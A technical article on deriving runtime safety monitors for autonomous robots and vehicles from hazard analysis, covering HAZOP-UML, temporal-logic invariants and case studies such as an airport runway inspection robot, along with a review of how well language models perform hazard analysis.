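# Deriving runtime safety monitors from hazard analysis: from safety objectives to monitorable requirements

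## What a safety monitor does and what has to be translated

A safety monitor is a component of a robot, vehicle or other autonomous system that observes the system while it operates and intervenes to keep it out of dangerous states. It is separate from the main controller, which directs the system as it performs its task. Other names for a safety monitor include safety bag, safety kernel, guardian agent and emergency layer.

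Engineers learn what a monitor should prevent from a hazard analysis, which they begin while they are still designing the system. The analysis produces sentences in ordinary language, such as "the robot platform must not collide with a human". A monitor cannot evaluate such a sentence, because it can only calculate with the signals it receives, such as a speed, a distance or a battery voltage, and compare the results with limits. Someone has to translate the sentence into a comparison, and if the translation is wrong, the monitor will prevent the wrong thing even when it works correctly.

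Two incidents from 2016 show why safety monitors matter. In May, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run time assurance, with the pilot as the "main controller". In July, a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping centre drove into a toddler and slightly injured him. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) reports that the child had fallen over and the robot did not detect him on the ground.

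### Why engineers keep the monitor separate and simple

Hobbs and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the main controller outputs a proposed command and the monitor checks it against the machine's current state. The command almost always passes through unchanged, but when it would lead to danger, the monitor alters it or substitutes a backup manoeuvre.

A controller has to balance speed, energy, comfort and progress along a route, and it may contain a neural network that nobody can fully analyse. The monitor deals only with safety, so it can be a small program, which is easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change the controller. They also warn that although a monitor raises confidence in a system, engineers still need some confidence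 in the controller itself.

Separation is also meant to stop a fault in the controller from spreading to the monitor, so the monitor needs its own means of observing and acting. Masson grants that checks built into the control software can detect more and recover more gracefully than an independent monitor with a few sensors and a brake. The argument for the independent monitor is that it still works when those checks have failed.

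In practice, a monitor may be only partly independent of the system it checks. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The monitor is written in a different programming language from the navigation software and can override all of that software's velocity commands. But in the prototype, both run on the same hardware and get their distance readings from the same lidar, a laser range scanner. If the lidar misses an obstacle, both programs miss it. Full separation remains a goal of the project.

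Runtime monitoring does not replace checking before deployment. Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases, but there are always more cases than anyone can run. Model checking is more thorough because a program searches every reachable state of a mathematical model of the system for violations. However, its result applies only to the model, which may differ from the real system, and a complex system can have too many states for any computer to search. A monitor checks only the current run and does not need a complete model of the system. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) gives the usual reason for using one, which is that autonomous systems are too complex, and their surroundings too uncertain, for complete verification in advance to be feasible in many cases.

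The approaches also work together. A monitor can check during operation that the assumptions behind a model-checking result still hold. And the monitor is itself software that somebody has to check before it flies. For drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, engineers wrote monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the case for letting them fly included a proof that the generated code was correct, along with randomised tests for crashes and for excessive use of time and memory. (Those monitors only raised an alarm. The ones that matter here also act.)

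### From a hazard to a requirement

The vocabulary of hazard analysis is partly standardised. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and its online dictionary, Electropedia (2013), includes damage to property or the environment as harm, along with injury. This definition of a hazard is broad enough to cover a sharp edge or a live wire, which a monitor can do nothing about.

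A narrower definition suits monitoring better. The *STPA Handbook*, the manual for the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. "Vehicle does not maintain safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard in this sense, while "brake failure" is a possible cause of one. The handbook describes confusing the two as a common mistake. With this distinction, a monitor can detect a hazard without having to diagnose its cause. For example, a monitor that checks a vehicle's distance from a wall can detect that it is too close, whether the cause is worn brakes, a software bug or a wet floor.

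Hazard analysis systematically identifies hazardous states and assesses how serious their consequences could be. Negating a hazard gives a safety objective, a statement in ordinary language of what must not happen. An observation is a variable the monitor can read or calculate, such as speed or the distance to an obstacle. An intervention is an action it can take, such as braking or blocking a command. A monitorable requirement is a formal condition that the monitor can check during operation from the signals it has.

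Deriving a safety monitor starts with identifying a hazard and stating a safety objective. The objective is then translated into a formula over observations, followed by thresholds and reactions, and the last step is to gather evidence that the monitor works. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the early steps with a mobile robot platform in an industrial setting. The hazard is that the platform runs into somebody. Analysts can find it with HAZOP-UML, a method that applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to diagrams of how people use the robot. The objective, already quoted, is that the robot platform must not collide with a human.

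The engineer then has to express the requirement in terms of what the platform can measure. The platform has no sensor that detects humans or imminent collisions, but it has a laser that measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and the monitor can calculate the platform's braking distance from its speed. The requirement becomes that the braking distance must stay smaller than the distance to any obstacle the laser senses.

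The requirement differs from the objective in three ways. First, "human" has become "any obstacle", so the platform will also brake for a pallet, which is cautious but loses some working time. Second, "collide" has become "be unable to stop in time", which a monitor needs because it has to act before contact. Third, and less obviously, the requirement protects only people whom the laser senses. If someone is lying below the beam, the comparison can hold until the platform hits them. People do end up on the floor, as the toddler in the shopping centre did.

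The next step is to set thresholds that leave the monitor enough time to act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer brake in time. The platform has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its monitor takes time to notice a change and its brakes take time to work, so if the monitor waits until the braking distance equals the measured distance, it will act too late. Engineers therefore add a safety margin so that the monitor acts earlier. Masson derives the size of the margin from a worst-case analysis of the machine's dynamics and the monitor's detection and reaction times.

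Someone must then decide what the monitor does at the threshold. The obvious reaction for the platform is to brake, but stopping is not safe everywhere, such as beside a radiation source. The reaction must also leave the machine able to work. A monitor that never released the brakes would meet the safety objective but keep the platform from doing its job. LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory behind SMOF, a framework for writing such rules, says from the outset that the monitor should ensure safety without reducing what the system can do.

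The last step is to gather evidence that people near the platform are safe. Engineers can prove properties of the rules, simulate them and test them on the machine, and each method supports a different part of that claim.

### A little temporal logic

Engineers write a requirement in a formal language so that they can prove things about it or generate a monitor from it automatically. Most requirements involve time, so the usual choice is a temporal logic.

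A state is the values of all the variables at one moment, such as a speed of 0.8 metres per second and a distance of 2.1 metres to the nearest obstacle. A trace is a sequence of states with their times, like a recording of one run. A comparison such as "speed is below 1" is true or false of a single state. Temporal operators extend such comparisons to a trace. "Always" means the condition holds in every state from now on, and "eventually" means it holds in at least one of those states.

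The nuclear inspection robot shows how the operators combine, and how a formula can lose part of its intended meaning. Benjumea and colleagues began with the objective that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. They made this concrete by requiring the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The formula they verified reads "always, if too close, then eventually stopped". It omits "immediately" because their model checker could not express time limits, so a robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy it, as they acknowledge. In the laboratory they moved obstacles into the robot's path while it was driving, and it stopped every time, so the physical tests supply some of the evidence that the proof does not. The proof also leaves out the lidar data and represents "too close" as a belief held by the monitoring program. It therefore covers only what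 the program does once it has that belief, and the lidar could still fail to produce it.

Signal temporal logic, or STL, puts the numbers back. It allows comparisons on measured signals and attaches time limits to the operators, so that an engineer can write "eventually within t seconds". Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, give this formula for a temperature T:

□₀₋₁₀₀ ( T > 100 → ◇₀₋₅ ( T < 90 ) )

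The square means "always", the diamond means "eventually", the arrow means "if … then", and the small numbers are minutes. The formula means that if the temperature is above 100 degrees at any moment in the next 100 minutes, it drops below 90 within 5 minutes of that moment.

A monitor has to evaluate such a formula while the trace is still growing. It may need 105 minutes of data to confirm that this one holds, 100 for the outer operator plus 5 for the inner one. But it can report a violation as soon as one overheating has gone 5 minutes without the temperature falling below 90. On a laptop, the software that Thomsen and colleagues wrote took about a third of a microsecond per sample for a formula of this shape, in its faster modes. Computing time seldom makes a requirement like this hard to monitor.

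STL also provides a measure of how close a trace came to breaking a rule. This measure, called robustness, is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a signal must always stay at or below 1.1. One trace came within 0.048 of the limit without exceeding it, so its robustness is 0.048. Another exceeded the limit by as much as 0.198, so its robustness is −0.198.

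For a safety monitor, the robustness value is more useful than the verdict, because a verdict of "violated" comes after the damage. The platform's requirement in STL is "always, braking distance < laser distance". If the laser reads 2.1 metres and the braking distance is 0.6 metres, the robustness is 1.5 metres, and it shrinks as the platform drives toward the obstacle. Setting a safety margin means choosing how much robustness should be left when the platform brakes.

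### What a perception network supplies

A laser measures distance, but a car that must treat pedestrians differently from other vehicles also has to identify what is at that distance, usually with a camera and a neural network. The network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs labels with positions, typically boxes drawn around objects, each with a score, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian". Training on labelled example images sets the network's many numerical weights, and nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, which would be hard to do. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries the dictionary's "a person going on foot", which, read strictly, excludes someone in a wheelchair. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that spelling out the body parts is no better, since "leg", "torso" and "head" are as hard to specify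 in pixels as "pedestrian". The training images therefore serve as an implicit specification, which *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes as lacking mathematical precision. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) had trouble writing perception requirements in advance, and often worked from driving scenarios and descriptions of the intended operating conditions instead. An engineer can still write the formula "always, braking distance < distance to the nearest pedestrian", but the distance now comes from a network that may have failed to detect the pedestrian.

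## Listing the hazards with HAZOP-UML and choosing those for the monitor

Some hazards are obvious, such as a mobile platform running into somebody. Others are harder to foresee because they come from the way people use a robot. For example, an operator may give a correct order at the wrong moment or load out-of-date information before a job. HAZOP-UML is a method for finding such hazards while the robot is still being designed. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the method for robots that work near people, and Guiochet's laboratory, LAAS-CNRS, uses it as the first step in deriving a monitor.

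HAZOP-UML combines two older tools. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry, where engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with no flow, more flow or reverse flow. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard notation for drawing how software and its users interact. In HAZOP-UML, engineers ask the same kind of questions about the steps of a mission instead of pipes.

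### Applying guide words to a mission

Masson applied the method to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to check the lights along airport runways. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends measuring the lights' brightness every month, and people did this by hand, typically between 1 and 4 in the morning. The robot has four wheels and a light sensor that extends to one side. The sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator supervises the robot on a tablet from the end of the runway but cannot see it in the dark.

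The analysts first describe the mission in use cases. A use case covers one thing that people do with the robot and the conditions that must hold before, during or after it. The analysts then draw a sequence diagram, which shows the use case as a series of messages between the participants. The diagram for measuring the lights of runway 1 has fifteen messages and two participants, the operator and the robot. The operator loads a map, defines the mission and starts it. The robot drives to the runway, follows one line of lamps to the end, turns round, follows the other line back and returns to base, reporting as it goes. Finally, the operator loads the results.

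Next, the analysts apply guide words to every message and condition. "No" means the step does not happen, "other than" means something else happens in its place, and "later" means the step happens too late. The analysts consider many deviations for each message, because they can vary its timing, its place in the sequence or the data it carries. If a deviation could happen, they record it in a table row with its effect, the severity of that effect and a safety recommendation.

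In the first message, the operator loads the map. Applying the guide word "other than" gives the deviation that the operator loads the wrong map. The robot then plans its route from false information, so it may fail to carry out the mission or, worse, drive through a prohibited zone. Masson rates the severity as high. The recommendation is to mark the prohibited zones so that the robot can detect them even with the wrong map, and to monitor the distance to them.

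The marking makes the monitoring worthwhile. If the monitor took its distances from the map the operator had loaded, and that map put the boundary in the wrong place, the monitor could overestimate the distance and let the robot drive in. This problem isn't apparent from the sentence "the robot must not enter a prohibited zone". The analysts found it by asking how the robot could end up in one.

Applying "other than" to the message that sends the robot to runway 1 gives a deviation in which the robot goes to another runway. That runway may be open for landing, so the robot could collide with a plane. The severity is again high, but this time the recommendations are for people. The control tower has to validate the mission, and the operator has to check that the robot is on the expected runway.

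### From 1,623 deviations to ten hazards

The whole analysis of the Sterela robot used 5 use cases with 24 conditions, and 5 sequence diagrams with 47 messages. Applying the guide words to these produced 1,623 deviations, or about 23 for each message or condition. The analysts interpreted only 226 of them as meaningful events in the mission, and 97 of those had a severity above zero. These 97 deviations reduced to 10 hazards, since many deviations can lead to the same harm.

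Someone still has to consider 1,623 combinations to find the 97 that matter, so software helps. Sterela extended its requirements editor to generate part of the diagrams and tables, and LAAS-CNRS wrote an open-source tool, Youcan, for the same purpose.

An earlier study of a factory robot from the manufacturer KUKA gave similar numbers. The robot, a mobile platform with an arm, picks up boxes and carries them through a workspace it shares with people. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) show some of the rows in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*. If the robot calculates no path for returning its arm to the home position, the task stops and nobody gets hurt, so the severity is "none". If it calculates a path but ignores the need to keep a box level, parts may fall on someone, which they rate as moderate. If it presents its gripper too late, when the user has stopped paying attention, the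 gripper may hit the user, which they rate as serious.

For the KUKA robot, about 100 rows had non-zero severity. They led to 13 safety invariants (conditions that must hold at all times), and the monitor could handle 7 of them. For the Sterela robot, the monitor could address 4 of the 10 hazards. These fractions are not directly comparable, because a hazard may yield several invariants or none. Still, in both studies the monitor could not handle about half of what the analysts found.

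### Choosing the hazards for the monitor

Masson assigns the ten hazards of the airport robot as follows.

| Hazard | What deals with it |
|---|---|
| Runway open to planes | Operating rule |
| Battery charge not sufficient | Operating rule |
| Lights not correctly verified | Operating rule |
| Operator unavailable | Operating rule |
| Robot falls during loading or unloading | Operating rule |
| Debris left on the runway | Mechanical structure |
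| Dangerous velocity | Monitor |
| Impossible to free the runway | Monitor |
| Movement in an unauthorised zone | Monitor |
| Collision with an obstacle | Monitor |

A hazard is suitable for the monitor if the monitor can observe it approaching and act in time to prevent it. Movement into an unauthorised zone meets both conditions, because the monitor can observe the robot's distance to the zone shrinking and apply the brakes before the robot enters.

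The robot cannot observe the open-runway hazard, because none of its measurements show whether a plane is about to land, although the control tower knows this. The battery is less clear-cut. A robot can read its own battery level, but Masson notes that it cannot do so precisely, and an imprecise reading is a poor basis for guaranteeing that the robot will get back. The monitor has no action that would deal with debris, since braking does not recover a part that has already fallen off. The remedy is to build the robot so that parts stay on.

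The result of the test depends on the robot's sensors and actuators. The first version of the KUKA monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not control the gripper, so it could not prevent the robot from picking up a box with the gripper already tilted. With a way to lock the gripper, the monitor could prevent this. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, existing monitors have very few interventions, such as cutting the power irreversibly. A monitor like that will fail the test for hazards that one with more interventions could handle. This is a good reason to apply the test early, while the designers can still add a sensor or a lock.

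The hazard "impossible to free the runway" concerns emergency landings, when the robot must get off the runway quickly. The first plan was for the robot to drive itself away. To rely on that, Sterela would have had to certify the navigation, the battery charge, the sensors and the actuators, and the robot might still have run out of power on the way. The analysts instead proposed that the robot's position be known with high reliability at all times, so that the operator can fetch it. The monitor only has to protect this narrower condition, which Masson later restated as a ban on moving when communication is not working.

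Masson points out that no method exists for breaking a hazard down in this way, so the result depends on the analyst's expertise. The solution here also relies on the operator being present, but the monitor does not cover "operator unavailable", which is another of the ten hazards. The monitor handles the blocked runway only while people keep to an operating rule.

### How the list can be wrong

If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody will ask whether the monitor can handle it. Analysts apply guide words only to what is in the diagrams, so anything else, such as a service vehicle crossing the runway, enters the table only if somebody happens to think of it while filling in an effect. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, identify this as a general problem for mobile robots. Conventional methods, developed for automatic machines, do not help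 analysts find "non-mission interactions", which are encounters with things unrelated to the robot's task. The security robot's collision with a toddler in 2016 is an example. A sequence diagram of a patrol would probably show the robot, a guard and perhaps a suspicious visitor, but not a small child lying on the floor.

HAZOP-UML also concentrates on how the robot is used, so analysts need other methods to find faults inside the robot. A thesis on autonomous vehicles, summarised by the Institut Louis Bachelier, pairs HAZOP-UML with FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis), in which analysts examine how each hardware and software component can fail. The thesis uses both methods to derive the requirements that a monitor checks between the control software and the actuators.

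A more detailed diagram covers more of the robot's behavior but gives analysts more deviations to examine. In the airport diagram, one message stands for the whole drive from the base to the runway. Analysts can ask what happens if the robot goes to the wrong runway, but the table has no rows for the individual turns and crossings along the way. Splitting the drive into ten messages would cover these steps but add roughly 200 deviations at the Sterela rate. Masson acknowledges that the analysts kept the work manageable partly by limiting the detail of the diagrams.

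Different analysts can also produce different lists for the same robot. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies*, a project web page, gives five safety invariants for the Sterela robot, including that it must not fall. Masson's thesis, from the same laboratory, gives four and treats falling only as a hazard of loading and unloading, which an operating rule covers. The plans for the robot may have changed between the two, but only a monitor built from the first list would need a way to detect a drop in the ground.

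It is harder to say how large such differences usually are. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, asserts that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) for one system, but does not test this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, provide a partial measurement. After training on the definitions and on difficult cases, two functional-safety engineers reviewed the same 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects and agreed about 90% of the time. This suggests that trained engineers can rate hazards consistently, but it is little evidence that they would identify the same hazards, because both were reviewing ones that somebody had already written down.

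No one can prove before deployment that a hazard list is complete. Siddique notes that some failures show up only in accidents years later, and that companies tend to keep their incident records private for legal and commercial reasons.

### Hazard analysis by language models

Filling in hundreds of table rows seems like a good job for a language model, and several groups tried it in 2025 and 2026. The studies below used classic HAZOP, the car industry's hazard analysis or STPA, which works from losses and hazards to the commands that could cause them. None used HAZOP-UML, but the tasks are similar enough for the results to be informative.

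*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, none of them recent when the paper came out. Each model received the same piping diagram and prompt and produced complete HAZOP worksheets without help. All the outputs scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet by experts, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently resemble an expert's closely and still be mostly wrong, so similarity scores in this field should be treated with caution.

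The safeguards these models proposed were also heavily biased towards procedures, which is a separate problem for anyone deriving a monitor. For the airport robot, a model with the same bias might recommend that the operator keep the robot out of prohibited zones and never suggest measuring its distance to them.

Wu and colleagues ran the largest test, with nine newer models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, unintended drive force from a car, in varying traffic, weather and road layouts. The models received three worked examples, described the hazard and then rated its risk. Another language model compared their descriptions with the engineers' own. An earlier check on 180 outputs had shown that its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers.

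Every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 at naming the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the malfunction leads to a dangerous event in the particular scenario was 0.20. The main fault was leaving out the circumstance that made the scenario dangerous. This omission is hard for a reviewer to spot because the description can still sound sensible.

The models also rated risk poorly. In the car industry, engineers rate how often a situation occurs, how badly people could be hurt and how well the driver could control the car, and a table converts the three ratings into a safety integrity level. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 at predicting this level, measured by macro-F1, which gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Among hazards that need a safety integrity level, the share the models rated as needing none rose from 14.9% to 41.0% when they were asked to write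 out their reasoning first. In HAZOP-UML, the equivalent mistake would be to give a dangerous deviation a severity of zero, which removes it before anyone considers the monitor.

Written reasoning did help the models estimate the time between a fault and the accident it can cause, which matters when choosing hazards for a monitor. It reduced the average error for eight of the nine models and nearly halved it for one.

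Studies of STPA reach similar conclusions, in less detail. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini do the analysis alone and found weaknesses in both, although ChatGPT generally did better. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (2025) compares several ways of dividing the work between ChatGPT and people when analysing an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT alone was too unreliable, but a carefully designed collaboration had the potential to outperform human experts.

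It is better not to ask a language model for a list of hazards in a single prompt, because the output tends to be inconsistent and hard to trace, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification*. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes a tool that works more like a HAZOP table. For every command a controller can give, the software creates an empty slot for each of four ways the command could be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system.

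The slots stop the model from skipping a combination, but the software creates them from a list of controllers and commands that the model writes. If the model leaves out a controller, there will be no slots for it. A participant missing from a sequence diagram leaves the same gap. Tetteh and colleagues also describe problems with such tools when they lack safeguards, including citing safety standards that do not exist and writing constraints, such as "the system should be safe", that are too vague to test and so cannot be monitored.

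How engineers use an AI model's draft may matter as much as the draft's quality. Siddique argues that engineers who start from such a draft spend most of their effort (an estimated 60 to 70%) checking what is in it, adopt its idea of what counts as a hazard, and doubt themselves when they think of something it lacks. The argument is theoretical. The most relevant experiment Siddique cites involved 758 consultants, not safety engineers. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who had its help did 19 percentage points worse than those without it.

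Siddique's remedy is for the analysts to write their own list before they use the model to look for omissions, or for the analysts and the model to produce separate lists that a lead analyst merges. Either would be easy to try with HAZOP-UML, because the diagrams and guide words already determine which rows the analysts have to consider. They could then use a model to look for people, vehicles and conditions that the diagrams leave out. The analysts would still need to check its suggestions, but a wrong one would take a few minutes to reject and would not remove any hazard from their list.

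## Turning a hazard sentence into a formula over observable variables

After choosing the hazards for the monitor, analysts still have to turn sentences about robots, people and runways into formulas about signals. Software engineers face this problem whenever a program has to produce an effect in the physical world. Jackson and Zave (1995) gave an influential account of it in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. They distinguish the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world, from the specification, which is what the machine must do at its interface with the world. In monitoring terms, their requirement is a safety objective and their specification is roughly a monitorable requirement.

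### Connecting the world to the machine

In Jackson and Zave's example, a computer controls the lock on a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that no more people enter than have paid. The computer receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when somebody enters, so it cannot count entries.

The computer can count pushes instead of entries. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push again until the previous visitor has gone through. So as long as pushes don't outnumber coins, entries don't either. The computer prevents a push by locking the barrier. Hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the computer has to lock the barrier within that time.

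These facts about the barrier hold whatever the computer does. They are domain assumptions, and they connect the specification to the requirement:

domain assumptions, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an engineer with two conflicting assumptions could "prove" that any robot is safe. According to Zave, engineers can also use the framework to determine exactly when requirements work is complete. By that standard, an engineer who has written a formula but no assumptions has not finished translating the objective.

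According to Jackson and Zave, a specification may mention only things that the machine shares with the world, such as signals, may constrain only what the machine controls, and may not depend on the future. "The robot must not collide with a human" breaks all three rules, because the robot has no signal for "human", does not control where people walk, and cannot wait to find out whether a collision happens. A formula over observable variables satisfies the first rule. Thresholds and reactions, which come later in the derivation, deal with the other two.

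### The assumptions behind the collision formula

For the factory platform, the monitor has to keep the braking distance smaller than the distance the laser measures. The argument that this protects people is short. While the formula holds, the platform can stop before it reaches the nearest thing the laser senses. If nobody in its path is closer than that, it can stop before it reaches anyone. Each step relies on assumptions about the world:

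| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The laser senses every person in the platform's path | Someone is lying below the beam |
| The measured distance is no greater than the true distance | The laser is out of alignment |
| The platform moves only in directions the laser covers | It reverses or turns on the spot |
| The platform stops within the calculated braking distance | The floor is oily or the load is too heavy |
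| Nobody moves towards the platform while it brakes | Someone walks towards it at 5 km/h, covering 1.4 metres each second |

The last assumption is too strong for a factory. The engineer can add a term to the formula for the distance a person might walk, and can also decide that walking into a stationary platform is harmless. Masson does both for the airport robot.

Among assumptions, Van Lamsweerde distinguishes hypotheses about the world from expectations, which prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce. "The load stays below 200 kilograms" would be an expectation of the factory's staff, so somebody has to write it into a procedure and tell them.

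### Writing the formula

For example, one of the invariants for the KUKA robot formalizes the objective that the arm must not be extended while the platform is moving faster than a maximum speed.

The engineer first decides what each noun and verb in the hazard sentence refers to. "Extended" is vague, since an arm can be halfway out. In Masson's account, it means that the arm reaches beyond the platform. Jackson and Zave call such a description a designation, and its purpose is to let people recognise the thing in the world. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research review, repeats their warning against vague or abstract terms.

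Next, the engineer finds a signal for each term. Here there are two observations, the platform's speed *s* and the arm's position *a*, which is 1 if the arm reaches beyond the platform and 0 if it does not. The safety invariant is then:

¬(a = 1 ∧ s ≥ s_max)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Negating the invariant gives the catastrophic states, the ones in which the robot violates it:

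a = 1 ∧ s ≥ s_max

Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues (2015) observe in *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* that requirements and hazards are often duals of each other, so the engineer can start with whichever is easier to state. For a combination of conditions, that is usually the hazard, because it is easy to make a mistake when writing the invariant directly. If the hazard is "the arm is not folded and the speed is at or above the maximum", the correct invariant is "the arm is folded *or* the speed is below the maximum". With "and" instead of "or", the formula would forbid the robot from ever extending its arm, even when parked.

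Finally, the engineer lists the assumptions. This formula relies on accurate readings of both variables. It also treats the platform's speed as the only relevant motion, so the engineer needs a separate invariant to protect people from an arm that swings while the platform is standing still.

### The four invariants of the airport robot

The airport robot has four hazards for its monitor: dangerous speed, movement into a prohibited zone, a runway that people cannot clear, and collision.

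Speed hazards are the simplest to translate. "The robot must not go too fast" becomes v < v_max, and the catastrophic states are those where v ≥ v_max. Masson's objective covers both linear and angular velocity, but the worked example has only one variable, the robot's velocity. The robot has four-wheel steering and can turn on the spot, which would swing its side-mounted light sensor round while the platform stayed in place. A full translation therefore needs a second comparison for the rate of turn.

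The prohibited-zone hazard translates into a formula almost as directly. The robot calculates its distance *d* to the zone from its own location and the zone's position, which is both marked and stored in the robot's memory. The invariant is d ≥ d_c, where d_c is the distance below which the robot counts as being in the zone. The marking is meant to guard against a wrong map, but if the robot's estimate of its own location is off by two metres, *d* can still be off by two metres.

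No signal shows whether people could clear the runway. The narrower objective, that the operator must always know where the robot is, has no signal either, because the monitor cannot observe what the operator knows. But the operator relies on locations that the robot transmits, and if these are correct, the operator can lose track of the robot only when communication fails. The invariant therefore becomes:

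¬(communication lost ∧ robot moving)

The monitor can evaluate this from the time since communication was lost and whether the robot is moving. If the robot stops as soon as the connection fails, its last reported location stays approximately right. For example, if it reports every five seconds and moves at 1.4 metres per second, it would be at most about seven metres from that location, plus its stopping distance.

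The formula still relies on an operator who has time to reach the robot and can move it. The monitor's reaction may leave the robot standing on the runway, which is safe only if the operator then removes it.

The collision hazard took the most work to turn into a formula. The two laser scanners at the bottom of the robot's platform could detect an obstacle but not its height. Height matters because the light sensor has to pass just above the lamps, but would hit a person standing there. With only those scanners, the safe rule was to keep the sensor away from every obstacle, including the lamps, which would have prevented the robot from doing its job.

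Masson's solution was a third lidar, higher up, on the arm that carries the light sensor. If a lower scanner detects something and the upper lidar does not, the obstacle is low. If the upper lidar detects it, the obstacle is high. This works only on the robot's right side, where the arm is, so the model treats obstacles everywhere else as high and possibly moving. In words, the catastrophic states are:

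robot moving ∧ (any obstacle at the platform ∨ a high obstacle at the sensor arm)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The first condition reflects a decision that touching a stationary robot is not dangerous, since the operator may need to touch it. Masson also assumes that low obstacles do not move, because no strategy could safely let the robot drive close to moving ones.

Another assumption is that the robot is not responsible for rear-end collisions, so the monitor needs to cover only the front and sides. This is reasonable only if the robot does not reverse or turn sharply into something behind it, so Masson adds two invariants that restrict the robot's direction and how tightly it can turn. Assumptions about the robot's own behaviour can often become invariants that the monitor can enforce.

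The first version of the model represented an obstacle as a single point with two coordinates, so it could not represent a wall, or two people on different sides of the robot. Masson replaced the coordinates with five zones around and beneath the robot, each of which can be empty or occupied. The formula changed little, but the model no longer recorded which places are next to each other, so Masson had to add this information as explicit constraints. One is that an obstacle cannot appear at the platform if that zone and its neighbours were all empty a moment earlier. Another is that low obstacles do not become high, which would be false if someone lying below the upper lidar's beam sat up.

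### What to do when there is no signal

*Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* says that a monitor can observe only part of the system, so engineers can expect some signals to be missing. They have several ways to deal with this.

They can add a sensor, as Masson did for the lamps. This leaves the objective unchanged, but the new sensor costs money and has to be reliable. Masson notes that writing the formulas can reveal that an observation is missing.

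A monitor can check a precondition of the hazard, as with the lost communication. If a hazard cannot occur without some condition, preventing that condition is enough. But a hazard may have several independent causes, and Masson warns that it may not be possible to turn all of them into invariants. The remaining causes need operating rules or a design change.

Engineers can also strengthen the condition so that it requires more than the objective does. The factory platform stops for any obstacle because it cannot distinguish humans from other obstacles. Jackson and Zave's turnstile similarly limits pushes instead of entries. They call this strengthening inevitable because nothing can stop a visitor from entering after they have pushed the barrier. Strengthening needs no new hardware, but it restricts what the robot can do.

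If none of these works, the hazard goes back to the designers or to the people who write the operating rules, as happened with debris on the runway.

Another option is to weaken the objective. For example, the monitor for the KUKA robot could not enforce a rule against tilting an open box of parts until it had a way to lock the gripper. The industrial partner pointed out that parts would fall only a short distance in the storage area, so the analysts limited the rule to the rest of the workspace. That monitor lacked an intervention, but engineers could also weaken an objective when a signal is missing. Masson treats weakening as undesirable and leaves it to experts, because it changes what counts as safe for the whole system.

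Requirements engineering already had a catalogue of such moves. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002) prove that there are exactly five reasons why an agent (a program, device or person) can be unable to achieve a goal. One is lack of monitorability, which means that the goal depends on a variable the agent can neither monitor nor control.

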